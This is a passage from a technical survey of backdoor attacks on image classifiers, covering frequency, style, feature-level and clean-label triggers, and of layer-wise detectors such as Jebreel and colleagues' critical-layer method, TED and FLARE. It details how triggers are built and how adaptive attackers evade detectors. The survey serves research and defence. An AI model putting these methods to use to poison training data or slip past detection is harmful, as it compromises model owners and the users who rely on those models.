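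Subtler triggers worked less well than BadNets when most of the network stayed frozen. In Abad and colleagues' tests with 2% of the data poisoned, WaNet reached a success rate of at most 59%, compared with 99% for BadNets. SSBA, which uses a neural network to hide a short string of text in each image, reached 90%. With 0.5% poisoned, SSBA reached at most 50% and WaNet 12%, which is close to chance with ten classes. Chen poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10 and reports 99.6% for WaNet. Abad and colleagues both poisoned less data and trained fewer layers, so it's unclear which difference mattered more.

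BppAttack, which Wang, Zhai and Ma published in 2022, uses colour quantisation. Quantisation rounds each colour value to one of a smaller number of levels:

$$x' = \Delta\cdot\mathrm{round}(x/\Delta)$$

With a step of $\Delta = 8$, for example, no pixel value changes by more than 4 out of 255. People rarely notice such small changes, but the values now fall on a coarse grid, and smooth areas such as sky show faint bands. The network has to learn this regularity, which is present in the fine detail across the whole image and doesn't depend on what the picture shows.

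Frequency triggers control the fine detail directly. Any image can be written as a sum of wave patterns, from low frequencies that capture broad areas of light and dark to high frequencies that change from one pixel to the next. The attacker alters the strength of certain waves and converts the result back into pixels. This method is appealing because changing a few frequencies produces many tiny pixel changes spread across the picture, as Tong Wang and colleagues explain in *Backdoor Attack through Frequency Domain* (2021). Their attack, FTrojan, needs access to only part of the training data.

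*SPD* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) pairs a frequency trigger with an ordinary pixel patch, a decoy meant to draw the defender's attention. The paper calls the frequency trigger the deep backdoor and the patch the shallow one, referring to how the attacker makes each trigger, not to layers of the network. To make the frequency trigger, a small network called an autoencoder writes random numbers from a chosen Gaussian distribution into the strength of the image's frequencies. The patch backdoor covers every class, which probably helps because some detectors look for one class that is unusually easy to reach with a small patch, and no class stands out when every class has one.

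In three network architectures, the frequency trigger succeeded on at least 99.9% of CIFAR-10 images and 99.6% of images from GTSRB, a collection of German traffic signs. The paper's supplementary tests compare it with four older triggers on a harder task, in which each class has its own target. On CIFAR-10, BadNets succeeded on 89.7% of images, WaNet on 88.8%, BppAttack on 88.2%, Blend on 86.2%, and SPD, the frequency trigger, on 95.2%. The older triggers differ by less than four percentage points, far less than the gap between BadNets and WaNet in Abad and colleagues' mostly frozen networks. The decoy doesn't protect the backdoor if a defender repairs the model anyway. Of the five repair methods that Yuan and colleagues tried on CIFAR-10, three cut the success rate below 2%, but one left it at 99.9%. They argue that owners seldom repair a model unless they have detected a backdoor.

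### Are high frequencies the easiest to exploit?

A network can use high-frequency detail that people overlook. In *High Frequency Component Helps Explain the Generalization of Convolutional Neural Networks*, Haohan Wang (2020) split a CIFAR-10 image into its high and low frequencies to see which part drove the prediction. He argues that several puzzles about neural networks, including adversarial examples, may arise because people rely too much on their own vision when they judge what is in the data.

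In *Rethinking CNN's Generalization to Backdoor Attack from Frequency Domain*, Rao, Wang and Liu (2024) apply this idea to backdoors and claim to prove that high-frequency components are more susceptible to perturbation than low-frequency ones. The paper was a poster at ICLR 2024, a peer-reviewed machine-learning conference.

The main evidence is an experiment with random noise. Let $F$ be the transform that turns an image into frequency coefficients, one for each wave, and let $Z = F(x)$. Rao and colleagues added a fixed noise pattern $r$, with values between $-1$ and $1$, to one band of frequencies:

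$$x' = F^{-1}\big[Z + \rho\, r\odot m\big]$$

The mask $m$ selects the frequency band and $\rho$ sets the trigger's strength. In the high band, a strength of 0.06 was enough for a high success rate. The low band needed 0.8, about 13 times as much, and still did worse. The proposed explanation is that low frequencies carry the content that determines an image's class, so a trigger there has to compete with what the network has already learned.

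Part of the factor of 13 may come from the bands' different sizes. In another experiment, Rao and colleagues defined the low band as roughly a ninth of the coefficients and the high band as about four ninths. If they used the same bands here, noise of equal strength had about four times as much energy in the high band, and the ratio corrected for this is closer to seven.

A ratio of seven is still large, but there is a simpler explanation than competition with the labels. Photographs vary much more in their low frequencies than in their high ones, so the same noise stands out more in the high band. The same effect appears in Seddik and Seddik's model, where a small trigger is enough along any direction in which clean images hardly vary. Scaling the noise to the natural variation in each band could separate the two explanations, but Rao and colleagues used the same scale in both bands.

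Rao and colleagues ran a more convincing test on the BadNets patch. They kept only its effect on the highest quarter of the frequency coefficients, which made the trigger hard to see. It still succeeded on 99.8% of CIFAR-10 images, compared with 99.99% for the full patch. For WaNet, the high-frequency part of the change was enough for a backdoor, but the network couldn't learn the low-frequency part. High frequencies are therefore often sufficient, but they aren't always necessary, since networks also learned the low-frequency part of the BadNets patch alone.

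*Stealthy Low-frequency Backdoor Attack against Deep Neural Networks* (Liu et al., 2023) plants a backdoor with a low-pass filter. The filter removes high frequencies, so the network may detect that fine detail is missing.

The evidence supports the claim that a network can learn a weaker trigger in the high frequencies than in the low ones, which is narrower than what Rao and colleagues claim. It doesn't follow that the high frequencies are the best place to hide a trigger. Zeng, Park and colleagues (2021) found in *Rethinking the Backdoor Attacks' Triggers* that many existing triggers leave severe high-frequency artifacts. These persist across datasets and image resolutions, and a defender can look for them.

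### Style

A style trigger changes the look of the whole scene in a way that people can see but may not find suspicious. *Deep Feature Space Trojan Attack of Neural Networks by Controlled Detoxification* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2020) describes an attack called DFST that makes ordinary images look as if they were taken at sunset. It produces the triggers with CycleGAN, a pair of image-generating networks that learn to translate between two collections of pictures without matched examples. The generator recolours and relights each picture differently, so there is no fixed pattern to find. The attacker keeps the generator secret and needs control of training.

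Cheng and colleagues define a feature-space trigger as one whose pixel changes vary from image to image. This definition is broad enough to include a BadNets patch, because overwriting a dark corner with white changes the pixels more than overwriting a bright one. A better reason to call DFST a feature-level attack is that it controls which features the network learns.

When Cheng and colleagues simply added relabelled sunset images to the training data, the success rate was high, but a plain purple filter activated the backdoor just as the full sunset style did. The network had learned the purplish tint, one of the simplest properties that sunset images share. Training changes the weights only as long as this reduces errors on the training images, and once the tint predicts the target class, learning a more complex description of a sunset reduces them little further. As a result, a small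 number of neurons in the early layers responded very differently to the original and sunset versions of an image.

Cheng and colleagues then retrained the network to stop it from relying on the tint, a process they call detoxification. They looked for the neurons with the largest differences and trained another image generator to reproduce what those neurons detected. In the first round, the result was mostly a colour filter. They added the tinted images to the training data with their correct labels, so that purple no longer predicted the target class but the full sunset style still did. The network then picked up another simple property, and they repeated the process until they could no longer find one. WaNet uses noisy warps for the same purpose, training on correctly labelled images that resemble triggered ones so that the network can't rely on a simpler cue.

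By the third round, the generator was recovering properties more complex than colour filters. Fewer neurons stood out, especially in the early layers, and reconstructing a working trigger from any one of them became harder. Cheng and colleagues conclude that the backdoor had come to rely on deeper features. The counts show that it depended less on a few early neurons, but it could still have used a weak signal spread over many early neurons, which would have fallen below their threshold.

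The tests covered nine classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, GTSRB, the face collection VGG-Face and a ten-class subset of ImageNet. After the initial poisoning, the two face classifiers assigned 85.2% and 92.0% of sunset images to the target class, and the other seven assigned at least 97.8%. Clean accuracy fell by 2.4 and 2.5 percentage points for the face classifiers and by less than one point for the others. In the six models trained on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, the attack's success rate was still at least 97.0% after detoxification, but clean accuracy in two of the CIFAR-10 models was 1.5 to 1.8 points lower than in the originals.

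ABS is a scanner that raises the activation of single neurons to see whether the prediction changes. It flagged five of the nine models before detoxification and none afterwards. This fits the idea that the simple cue had made the backdoor easier to detect, although ABS missed four of the models even before detoxification.

The sunset trigger changes images enough to lower the accuracy of clean classifiers. They recognised only 55% to 88% of sunset images correctly, compared with 82% to 97% of ordinary images. Instagram-style filters and fake reflections caused more errors than the sunset style on the CIFAR-10 and GTSRB classifiers, but slightly fewer on ImageNet. Cheng and colleagues argue that the sunset images look more natural than those of earlier attacks, but they base this on example pictures and the classifiers' accuracy, not on a test with people.

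Higher-level triggers are not always harder to remove. Cheng and colleagues put three kinds of backdoored model through adversarial training, which uses deliberately perturbed images to make a model more robust. In the stronger of two versions of this training, on traffic signs, the success rate of a simple colour filter fell from 99% to between 42% and 44%. The detoxified sunset trigger stayed at 97% or higher, and the patch, which is a lower-level trigger than the colour filter, stayed at 100%.

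### Changing high-level features

Chen's attack begins inside the network rather than in the picture. In a late convolutional layer, each filter produces a map, or channel, that shows where the filter's pattern appears. A channel-attention module scores each channel's importance to the image and multiplies the channel by that score. This strengthens the most important features and weakens the others. Chen calls the rescaled maps, $t$, the trigger.

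An image-generating network then produces a picture $\hat x$ that looks like the original $x$ but has features $\hat t$ close to the rescaled ones. It minimises

$$L = \lambda_1\lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2 + \lambda_2\lVert t-\hat t\rVert^2$$

summed over the images, where $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ balance invisibility against the change in features. The generator also receives the original's early-layer features, which preserve edges and textures. The attacker relabels the resulting pictures as the target class.

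Chen assumes that the attacker can alter the training data and knows the victim model's architecture, but doesn't control how the model is trained. The method also uses a pretrained copy of the victim model to compute the features, so in practice the attacker needs a good surrogate model.

With 10% of the images poisoned, the success rate was 99.8% or 99.9% on CIFAR-10, GTSRB and ImageNet. BadNets and Blend both reached 100% on CIFAR-10, although Chen describes the attack's success rate as higher than that of other attacks. Clean accuracy on ImageNet fell from 89.4% to 87.6%. The attack's advantage is that its trigger is less visible. On CIFAR-10, its typical pixel change was about 7 out of 255, half that of the BadNets patch and slightly less than WaNet's. On GTSRB's traffic signs, though, the BadNets patch changed the image slightly less. Chen tested the attack against only two defences.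 One removes the most influential region of an image and the other searches for a small fixed patch, so neither suits a trigger that covers the whole picture.

None of these tests shows that the victim network uses high-level features to recognise the trigger. Every poisoned picture comes from the same generator, and such generators can leave a faint texture. The network might learn that texture and ignore the rescaled channels, just as Cheng and colleagues' network learned purple instead of sunset. A test like theirs, with correctly labelled pictures from the same generator but without the rescaling, would help to show which of the two the network learned.

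### Objects and natural properties

Some triggers are objects or properties of the photographed scene. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov distinguish physical triggers, real objects that someone places in the scene, from semantic triggers, which already occur in some images, like the rare car colour. If the training data contain too few examples of a semantic trigger, the attacker can create more. The network has to recognise the object or property in different positions and lighting, as it does for its normal classes.

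A semantic trigger has to be rare. The correct label and the attacker's label conflict on pictures that contain it, and a backdoored model cannot give both. If the trigger is common, clean accuracy falls and users notice the errors.

*Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* studies an attacker who changes labels but no images. Many companies pay outsiders to label their data, and a dishonest labeller could choose a natural property, such as "taken on a cloudy day", and give every image with that property the target label. The labeller doesn't need access to the model or knowledge of its architecture. The property has to be simple enough for the network to learn it before it learns another way to fit the labels. It should also be easy to add to a new image. An earlier clean-image attack used combinations of objects, such as a pedestrian, a car and a traffic light, but it applied only to classifiers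 that give an image several labels, and the attacker had no way to add the trigger afterwards.

The cloudy day is only an illustration. The CIFAR-10 experiments used a weighted sum of the pixel values in the three-by-three area at the bottom-right corner. The attack relabelled the 5% of training images with the highest sums as frogs. It is called "clean-image" because it changes only the labels. The trigger occurs naturally in the images, but it is just as low-level as a BadNets patch.

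A 20-layer ResNet classified 89.9% of the test images that already had the property as frogs. When the attacker made small changes to the corner of other images to give them the property, 48.2% were classified as frogs. For a small vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches, the rates were 62.7% and 39.1%. Before training, both rates were about 10%. At a poisoning rate of 2%, most of the edited images were not classified as frogs, but images that already had the property were still likely to be.

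The attack also makes the model mislabel ordinary images, which its success rates don't measure. If about 5% of new images have the property by chance and nine in ten of those are not frogs, the ResNet will mislabel about 4% of all ordinary images as frogs. The paper describes the loss of accuracy as slight, but a user could well notice the model wrongly predicting the same class again and again. In the training data, the false labels are spread over many classes, so they look more like ordinary labelling mistakes.

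### The levels compared

The access column gives the least that the attacker needs in the published version of each attack.

| What carries the trigger | What changes in the picture | What the network must learn | Access needed | What may give it away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch (BadNets) | A small block of pixels | A fixed local pattern | Training images and labels | A visible patch, and predictions that depend on it |
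| Blended pattern (Blend) | Every pixel, by a share of one pattern | Weak evidence from across the image | Training images and labels | A visible overlay if the pattern is strong |
| Warping (WaNet) | The position of pixels | A particular distortion | Control of training | Wrong labels and high-frequency traces |
| Colour levels (BppAttack) or frequencies (FTrojan, SPD) | Fine detail across the image | A regularity in that detail | Training images and labels for FTrojan | Wrong labels, and often high-frequency traces |
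| Style (DFST) | Colour and lighting of the scene | At first a simple tint, then a more complex style | Control of training | Unusual lighting, and a few conspicuous neurons before detoxification |
| High-level feature maps (Chen) | Small changes that shift late-layer features | Rescaled features, or possibly the generator's own texture | Training images and labels, and the victim's architecture | Wrong labels |
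| Objects and rare properties (semantic triggers) | Nothing at test time | The object or property itself | Training data, or the training code | Errors on ordinary images that contain it |
| A natural pixel property (*Clean-image Backdoor Attacks*) | Nothing in training, and at most a few pixels at test time | A simple score computed from the corner | Labels only | Wrong labels, and too many predictions of one class |

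## At which layer does a trigger change the prediction?

A triggered picture of a dog is almost identical to the original, but a backdoored classifier labels it "truck". Its features must therefore shift towards those of a truck somewhere between the input and the output. Many detectors examine only the penultimate layer, where this shift may already be complete. Jebreel, Domingo-Ferrer and Li (2023), in *Defending Against Backdoor Attacks by Layer-wise Feature Analysis*, compared clean and triggered images at every layer and found that the difference is often greatest at an earlier layer.

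### Clean images arrive first

The comparison needs a reference point for the target class $t$ at each layer $l$. Jebreel and colleagues use the centroid, which is the average of the features $a_i^l$ over a set $X_t$ of clean images of that class:

$$\hat a_t^l = \frac{1}{|X_t|}\sum_{i \in X_t} a_i^l$$

They then measure how closely the features of any image $j$ point in the same direction as the centroid:

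$$cs_j^l = \frac{a_j^l\cdot \hat a_t^l}{\lVert a_j^l\rVert\,\lVert \hat a_t^l\rVert}$$

This cosine similarity is 1 when the directions match and 0 when they are at right angles. The length of the feature vector does not affect it.

Jebreel and colleagues trained ResNet-18 and the smaller MobileNetV2 on CIFAR-10 and on GTSRB's traffic signs, with six attacks on each of the four pairings of network and dataset. The attacks were BadNets, Blend, WaNet, SSBA, a clean-label attack that distorts images of the target class before adding a patch, and IAD, which generates a different visible pattern for each image. The researchers computed the centroids from a tenth of the clean test images of the target class. They then averaged the similarities separately for clean and triggered images that the model assigned to that class.

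In the second half of the network, the clean images moved towards the centroid first, and the triggered images followed a few layers later. The gap between the two averages therefore grew, peaked and shrank again. The layer where it peaked is the critical layer. In the MobileNetV2 trained on GTSRB, clean and BadNets images had become similar again by the end of the feature extractor, so a detector there would have had little to distinguish them by.

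Jebreel and colleagues say the delay occurs because the trigger is "not yet activated" in the layers where clean images are already approaching their class. Their measurements show when the features turn towards the target class, but not when the network first detects the trigger. A few early features that respond only to the patch, like those Gu and colleagues apparently found in their digit classifier, can pass the signal through many layers without much changing the overall direction of the features. Jebreel and colleagues only observed the features, but finding out which layer causes the wrong prediction requires altering that layer's features and checking whether the prediction changes, as Gu and colleagues did with late neurons in their road-sign detector.

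### Finding the layer without a triggered image

A defender usually has no triggered images, so cannot measure the gap. Jebreel and colleagues instead look for the layer at which clean images make their largest single jump towards the centroid. The critical layer, where the gap is largest, was this layer or one of the two before it in all their experiments except WaNet on GTSRB with MobileNetV2. Even there, the three layers showed a clear difference.

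Their detector screens images as they reach a finished model. It needs access to the model's features and a small set of clean images, but the defender doesn't have to know the target class. The preparation is the same for every class:

1. Compute the centroid of the clean images at each layer in the second half of the network.
2. Average the clean images' similarity to the centroid at each of these layers.
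3. Find the layer with the largest jump in average similarity. For each clean image, add up its similarities at that layer and the two before it, and record the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of these sums.

When the model assigns a new image to the class, the detector adds up the image's similarities at the same three layers. It flags the image if the sum is below $\mu - 2.5\sigma$.

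Here is an invented example for the class "truck" in a network of ten layers, the last of which gives the class scores.

| Layer | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean trucks (average similarity) | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Jump from the layer before | – | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| A triggered dog | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.90 | 0.95 |

The largest jump is at layer 8, so the detector uses layers 6 to 8. The average clean sum is $0.65 + 0.70 + 0.86 = 2.21$. If the standard deviation is 0.08, the detector flags any sum below $2.21 - 2.5\times0.08 = 2.01$. The dog's sum is 1.75, so the detector flags it. At layer 9, the penultimate layer, the dog is only 0.03 below the average truck. With a standard deviation of 0.02 there, it would be 1.5 standard deviations below average and would pass.

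### How much does the choice of layer matter?

On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, the detector caught an average of 98.09% of triggered images over the six attacks and raised false alarms on 1.34% of clean ones. On GTSRB with MobileNetV2, it caught 100%, with 5.92% false alarms. Activation clustering, an older detector that splits the penultimate-layer features of each class into two groups, caught 96.94% of triggered images on CIFAR-10 but also flagged 31.83% of clean ones. On GTSRB, it caught only 24.74% of triggered images.

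This comparison changed both the dataset and the network, so we can't tell which made activation clustering fail. The detection tests left out the other two pairings of dataset and network. A smaller test by Jebreel and colleagues is more informative because it changes only the layers. They ran three detectors on the same GTSRB model with a BadNets backdoor, first with penultimate features and then with features from the layers their method selects. One detector, SCAn, tests statistically whether the images assigned to a class come from two groups.

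| Detector | Caught, penultimate features | Caught, selected layers | False alarms, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation clustering | 0.3% | 96.3% | 8.8% and 7.7% |
| SCAn | 46.1% | 86.2% | 2.6% and 2.0% |
| Jebreel and colleagues | 1.3% | 99.99% | 4.9% and 6.2% |

This is strong evidence that the older detectors used the wrong layer in this model. The improvement doesn't depend on cosine similarity, since the other two detectors use different statistics. But the result covers only one attack on one model, and detection at the penultimate layer doesn't always work so poorly. Jebreel and colleagues also tested their detector on individual layers of the CIFAR-10 network, in which layer 9 is the penultimate layer and layer 10 the output.

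| Features used | WaNet images caught | IAD images caught |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 7 | 68.8% | 88.8% |
| Layer 8 | 98.1% | 99.7% |
| Layer 9 | 59.8% | 99.1% |
| Layer 10 | 0% | 2.4% |
| The three selected layers | 91.0% | 99.1% |

For IAD, the penultimate layer worked as well as the three selected layers. For WaNet, layer 8 alone would have done seven percentage points better than those three. The largest jump for clean images was at layer 9 in the WaNet model and at layer 8 in the IAD model, so a defender who used only the layer with the largest jump would have chosen badly for WaNet. Adding up three layers protects against that mistake but gives up some accuracy.

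Detection also depends on how the features are compared. When Jebreel and colleagues replaced cosine similarity with ordinary distance and kept the threshold at 2.5 standard deviations, detection of IAD on CIFAR-10 fell from 99.1% to 53.1%. They suggest that the direction of the features is more useful for detection than their length.

The detector would block about one clean GTSRB sign in 17, which would be a nuisance in practice. If the sums followed a normal distribution, a threshold of 2.5 standard deviations would flag only 0.6% of clean images. The small reference set may partly explain the excess. The defender had 1,263 clean images for GTSRB's 43 classes, or about 29 per class, compared with 100 per class for CIFAR-10. The detector also uses the same images to compute the centroid and the spread around it, which tends to underestimate the spread.

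### If the attacker knows about the detector

Jebreel and colleagues tested an attacker who controls training and adds a penalty that pulls the features of triggered images towards the clean centroids. The training objective becomes

$$(1-\beta)L_{\text{org}} + \beta L_{\text{cd}}$$

where $L_{\text{org}}$ is the ordinary loss, $L_{\text{cd}}$ is the cosine distance to the centroids and $\beta$ sets the balance. They tried this with BadNets on CIFAR-10. At $\beta = 0.9$, their detector still caught 94.2% of triggered images, down from 99.4% without the penalty. Activation clustering caught 26.2% and SCAn none. The attack still succeeded on 96.9% of triggered images, and clean accuracy was 90.3%, about one percentage point lower than without the penalty.

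A slightly larger penalty defeated all three detectors. At $\beta = 0.91$, Jebreel and colleagues' detector caught only 24.2%, and at 0.92 it caught nothing. However, clean accuracy fell to 80.0% and then 69.1%, and they argue that the owner would reject such a model. The IJCAI 2024 version of the paper, *Defending Against Backdoor Attacks by Layer-wise Feature Analysis (Extended Abstract)*, reports a slight fall in detection and a loss of accuracy that the owner would notice. In the full results, these happen at different values of $\beta$. Accuracy hardly changed while detection fell only slightly, and the detector had mostly stopped working by the time accuracy fell noticeably.

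An owner can notice the attack from the loss of accuracy only if they know what accuracy to expect. Jebreel and colleagues tested only one trigger and one kind of penalty, so a better-designed attack might reduce accuracy less.

The rest of the evidence is limited too. All six attacks date from 2021 or earlier, each has a single target class, and every image measures 32 by 32 pixels. Detection of BadNets stayed above 99% at poisoning rates from 1% to 10%, but 1% of CIFAR-10 is 500 images, a hundred times as many as Feng and colleagues needed. The tests also include no style trigger such as DFST, which matters because Cheng and colleagues designed its detoxification to make the backdoor rely on deeper features.

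### Following one image through every layer

Another approach avoids choosing a layer. *Robust Backdoor Detection for Deep Learning via Topological Evolution Dynamics* (Mo, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) introduces TED, a method that checks whether an image's whole path through the network is plausible for the class that the model predicts.

Distances at different layers are hard to compare because the layers have different numbers of features, so TED uses ranks. The defender stores the features of some clean images from every class, say 100 from each of ten. Suppose the model labels a new image "truck". At each layer, TED sorts the 1,000 stored images by their distance from the new one and records the position of the nearest truck. For a real truck, this position should be near the top of the list at every layer. For a dog image with the trigger, the nearest truck might be in 60th place in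 the early layers and reach first place only at the end. The positions at all layers form the image's path. An outlier detector fitted to the paths of clean images then flags new images whose paths look unusual.

Mo and colleagues designed a difficult attack, SSDT, to test TED. The attacker controls training and makes the trigger work only on images of one source class. Each image needs its own pattern, and a pattern made for one image fails on another. TED caught all the successful triggered images on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, with false alarms on 4.6% to 5.5% of clean images. SCAn caught 44%, 36.5% and 99.5%, respectively. Beatrix, which examines correlations between features at the penultimate layer, caught 82.5%, 90% and 100%. On CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, Beatrix also flagged 47% and 63% of triggered images from other classes, which the model still classified correctly. Mo and colleagues count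 these as false alarms, though some defenders would want them flagged.

Using all the layers did not always improve detection. Against IAD on CIFAR-10, TED caught 91.6% of triggered images, while Beatrix caught 99.0%. TED can also need a lot of clean data. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, Mo and colleagues gave it 200 clean images per class, and it ranked a random triggered image as more suspicious than a random clean one 99.7% of the time.

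An attacker cannot optimise the ranks directly, because a small change in the features usually leaves them unchanged, so training has no gradient to use. Mo and colleagues tried three indirect penalties on MNIST, and TED still detected every triggered image. One penalty made triggered images match clean target images in only the first few layers, and their paths then looked abnormal in the middle layers. They also relabelled part of the clean data so that wrongly labelled images would gather around the triggered ones. TED detected every triggered image until the share of relabelled images passed 20%. At 50%, it detected half of them, but accuracy on the target class had also fallen to 50%.

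Mo and colleagues attribute this resilience to ranks capturing "the very nature" of clean and triggered images. However, *TED-LaST* (2025) reports that two adaptive attacks, Adap-Blend and Adap-Patch, can evade TED. Both add the trigger to some training images that keep their correct labels, which makes triggered and clean images harder to separate. To counter them, *TED-LaST* uses labels to guide the tracking and gives some layers more weight than others. It claims a precision above 90%, meaning that more than 90% of the images it flags are triggered. *TED++* (2025) instead checks at each layer whether an image stays close to the region that clean images of its class occupy, and needs at least two clean images per class. *TMT* (2026) extends the idea to models that control robots. It predicts how features should change from one layer to the next and, after a confirmed attack, measures where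 the prediction failed.

### Searching the training set across layers

*FLARE* (Hou, Luo and colleagues, 2024) looks for poisoned images in the training data instead of checking images at run time. It covers attacks without a single target class. In an all-to-all attack, the trigger shifts each class to the next one, so dogs are classified as frogs and frogs as horses. In an untargeted attack, the attacker gives each poisoned image a random label.

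In these attacks, the layer that best separated poisoned from clean images varied. In an all-to-all BadNets attack on CIFAR-10, the two formed visibly separate groups in the shallow and middle layers, but the separation faded in the deep ones. With all-to-all WaNet, most layers showed little separation. These results are compatible with the late critical layer that Jebreel and colleagues found. Hou and colleagues plotted images of all classes and looked for any separation, whereas similarity to a centroid measures progress towards one class. A patch can make an image stand out in an early layer long before its features resemble those of the target class.

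FLARE trains a network on the suspicious data and uses all of its hidden layers. For each filter, it compares the values in the filter's map with their usual mean and spread and keeps only the most unusual value. It combines these values into a description of each image, then divides the dataset into two groups. Deep features tend to split clean images by class, which would hide the division between clean and poisoned images, so FLARE drops the last layers one at a time until the clean images form one stable group. It then treats the more stable of the two groups as poisoned, because images with the same trigger tend to stay tightly packed. In a test of the layer-dropping step, the false alarm rate fell from 20.15% to zero.

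Hou and colleagues tested 22 attacks on CIFAR-10 with 10% of the data poisoned. FLARE found at least 95.8% of the poisoned images in 21 of them and 80.5% in the other, an untargeted version of WaNet. Its false-alarm rate never exceeded 0.3%. Activation clustering found less than 1% of the poisoned images in every all-to-all and untargeted attack. It also found none in the clean-label attack, but that test is odd because 10% of CIFAR-10 is 5,000 images, exactly the size of one class. A clean-label attacker would therefore have to alter the entire target class, leaving no clean images in it for clustering to separate from the poisoned ones.

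Adap-Patch is one of the attacks that *TED-LaST* reports as evading TED. FLARE found 92.1% of its poisoned images, with 1.05% false alarms. Adap-Patch was the only attack in the paper designed to reduce the separation between poisoned and clean features, and it was not designed to evade FLARE. FLARE also depends on a threshold for deciding when the clean group is stable. Raising it from the default of 0.02 to 0.04 increased false alarms in the clean-label attack from zero to 33.9%.

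### When is one layer enough?

One layer can be enough if the attack has a single target class, the attacker hasn't trained the features to match clean ones, and the defender can find a suitable layer. In that situation, a better layer took activation clustering from 0.3% to 96.3%. Clean images can guide the choice of layer, but the WaNet results show that this choice can be off by one. Checking the adjacent layers as well guards against that and takes little extra work.

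A defender who doesn't know what kind of attack to expect has more reason to use layers from different depths. An all-to-all attack may leave its clearest trace before the layers that Jebreel and colleagues' detector examines. An attacker who hides the trace at one depth may still leave it at another, as happened with Mo and colleagues' early-layer penalty.

Detection doesn't require the full output of every layer. When Mo and colleagues used only a random quarter of the convolutional layers, TED's accuracy mostly stayed above 90%. A version of FLARE that Hou and colleagues limited to a single number from each layer still found at least 88% of the poisoned images in each of five attacks. Shallow networks have fewer layers to spare. In a network with four layers, TED ranked a triggered image above a clean one only 74% of the time when it used convolutional layers alone, compared with 98% when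 it also used the other layers' outputs.

Comparing the detectors directly would require running them on the same models at the same false-alarm rate. Jebreel and colleagues didn't test SSDT or all-to-all attacks, and neither Mo and colleagues nor Hou and colleagues included the critical-layer detector in their comparisons. There is therefore good evidence that spreading detection across layers works better than using the penultimate layer, but not that it works better than using one well-chosen layer.

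## What does an attacker gain by choosing or controlling the feature extractor?

Jebreel and colleagues' detector works because, at some layer, the features of a dog image with the trigger differ from those of a truck image. An attacker who can compute features in advance can look for a trigger that reduces this difference. If they can only alter training images, they have to design the trigger on a surrogate model and hope that the victim's network responds in the same way. An attacker who controls training can change the features themselves by penalising those that would give the trigger away. A supplier of pretrained extractors can affect every classifier that other people build on them.

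The designers of these attacks ran nearly all the tests themselves. They also re-ran older attacks for comparison, which gives some outside evidence about the older attacks, but they had little reason to tune them carefully.

### Competing with a real truck

A clean-label attacker adds the trigger to correctly labelled images, such as trucks labelled "truck", that the network can already recognise without it. Once the network classifies an altered truck correctly, the trigger can hardly reduce the error any further, so the network doesn't learn a faint trigger. It learns the trigger only if the trigger hides some of the truck's natural features or is better evidence for "truck" than those features are.

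*FFCBA* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a clean-label attack meant to target every class at once. The attacker alters a few images in each class, and can later make the model assign any image to any class by adding that class's trigger. Older clean-label attacks don't extend easily to this task. When Yin and colleagues ran two of them with a different random seed for each class, the average success rate was 11.1% for Narcissus and 15.3% for COMBAT.

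In FFCBA, an image-generating network takes a picture $x$ and a class $t$ and produces faint noise $n_t(x)$. The main aim is to make

$$\lVert h_s(x+n_t(x)) - \mu_t\rVert$$

small, where $h_s$ is the surrogate's feature extractor and $\mu_t$ is the average of the class's clean images in its feature space. This keeps the triggers for one class alike and separates them from those for other classes. It also makes the truck trigger resemble a truck's natural features, so training on ordinary trucks should strengthen the network's response to it. That is the proposed reason why few altered images are enough.

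The attack has two variants, which train the generator on different pictures. The feature-spanning variant, FSBA, uses pictures of trucks whose fine detail has been disturbed until the surrogate often fails to recognise them, and the generator is trained to produce noise that makes them look like trucks to the surrogate again. The feature-migrating variant, FMBA, uses mostly pictures of other classes, such as dogs and ships, and the generator is trained to make these look like trucks to the surrogate.

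FMBA relies on the idea that noise strong enough to hide a dog's features can also hide a truck's, because the features of different classes are about equally strong in a balanced dataset. Yin and colleagues' proof of this treats the network as a weighted vote among training images, in which images more similar to the input count for more, and assumes that a picture is about equally similar to every image in a given class. They claim this assumption holds for MNIST and GTSRB, but they ran their experiments on CIFAR-10, Animals90 and ImageNet100, so the proof doesn't cover the datasets they used.

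Both variants of the attack altered 0.4% of the training images, which for CIFAR-10 is 200 images, or 20 per class. With a ResNet-18 as the surrogate and either a ResNet-18 or a VGG19 as the victim, both variants succeeded on at least 99.3% of triggered images on average. Clean accuracy fell by at most 1.9 percentage points.

Some of this success doesn't depend on the poison. Yin and colleagues tried FMBA's triggers on two ImageNet100 networks that had no backdoor, and the triggers still fooled them 29.7% and 27.3% of the time, where random guessing would give 1%. They cite these figures to show that the attack needs a backdoor, and poisoning does add about 70 percentage points. But the figures also show that the trigger is partly an adversarial example that transfers between networks. Yin and colleagues don't report the same test for FSBA.

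### Must the surrogate resemble the victim?

For FSBA, the choice of surrogate can matter a great deal. These are Yin and colleagues' own measurements.

| Dataset | Surrogate | Victim | FSBA success | FMBA success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 | 97.0% | 99.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | Vision transformer | 74.1% | 99.9% |
| ImageNet100 | ResNet-18 | Vision transformer | 99.1% | 99.2% |
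| ImageNet100 | Vision transformer | ResNet-50 | 70.5% | 99.1% |
| ImageNet100 | Vision transformer | DenseNet-121 | 62.1% | 99.3% |
| ImageNet100 | Vision transformer | VGG19 | 99.5% | 99.6% |

FSBA's failures don't follow differences in architecture as regularly as Yin and colleagues' explanation suggests. Triggers designed on a vision transformer worked on one convolutional network, VGG19, but often failed on another, DenseNet-121. Triggers designed on ResNet-18 transferred to a vision transformer on ImageNet100 but much less well on CIFAR-10. An attacker who used FSBA without knowing the victim's architecture could not easily predict the result.

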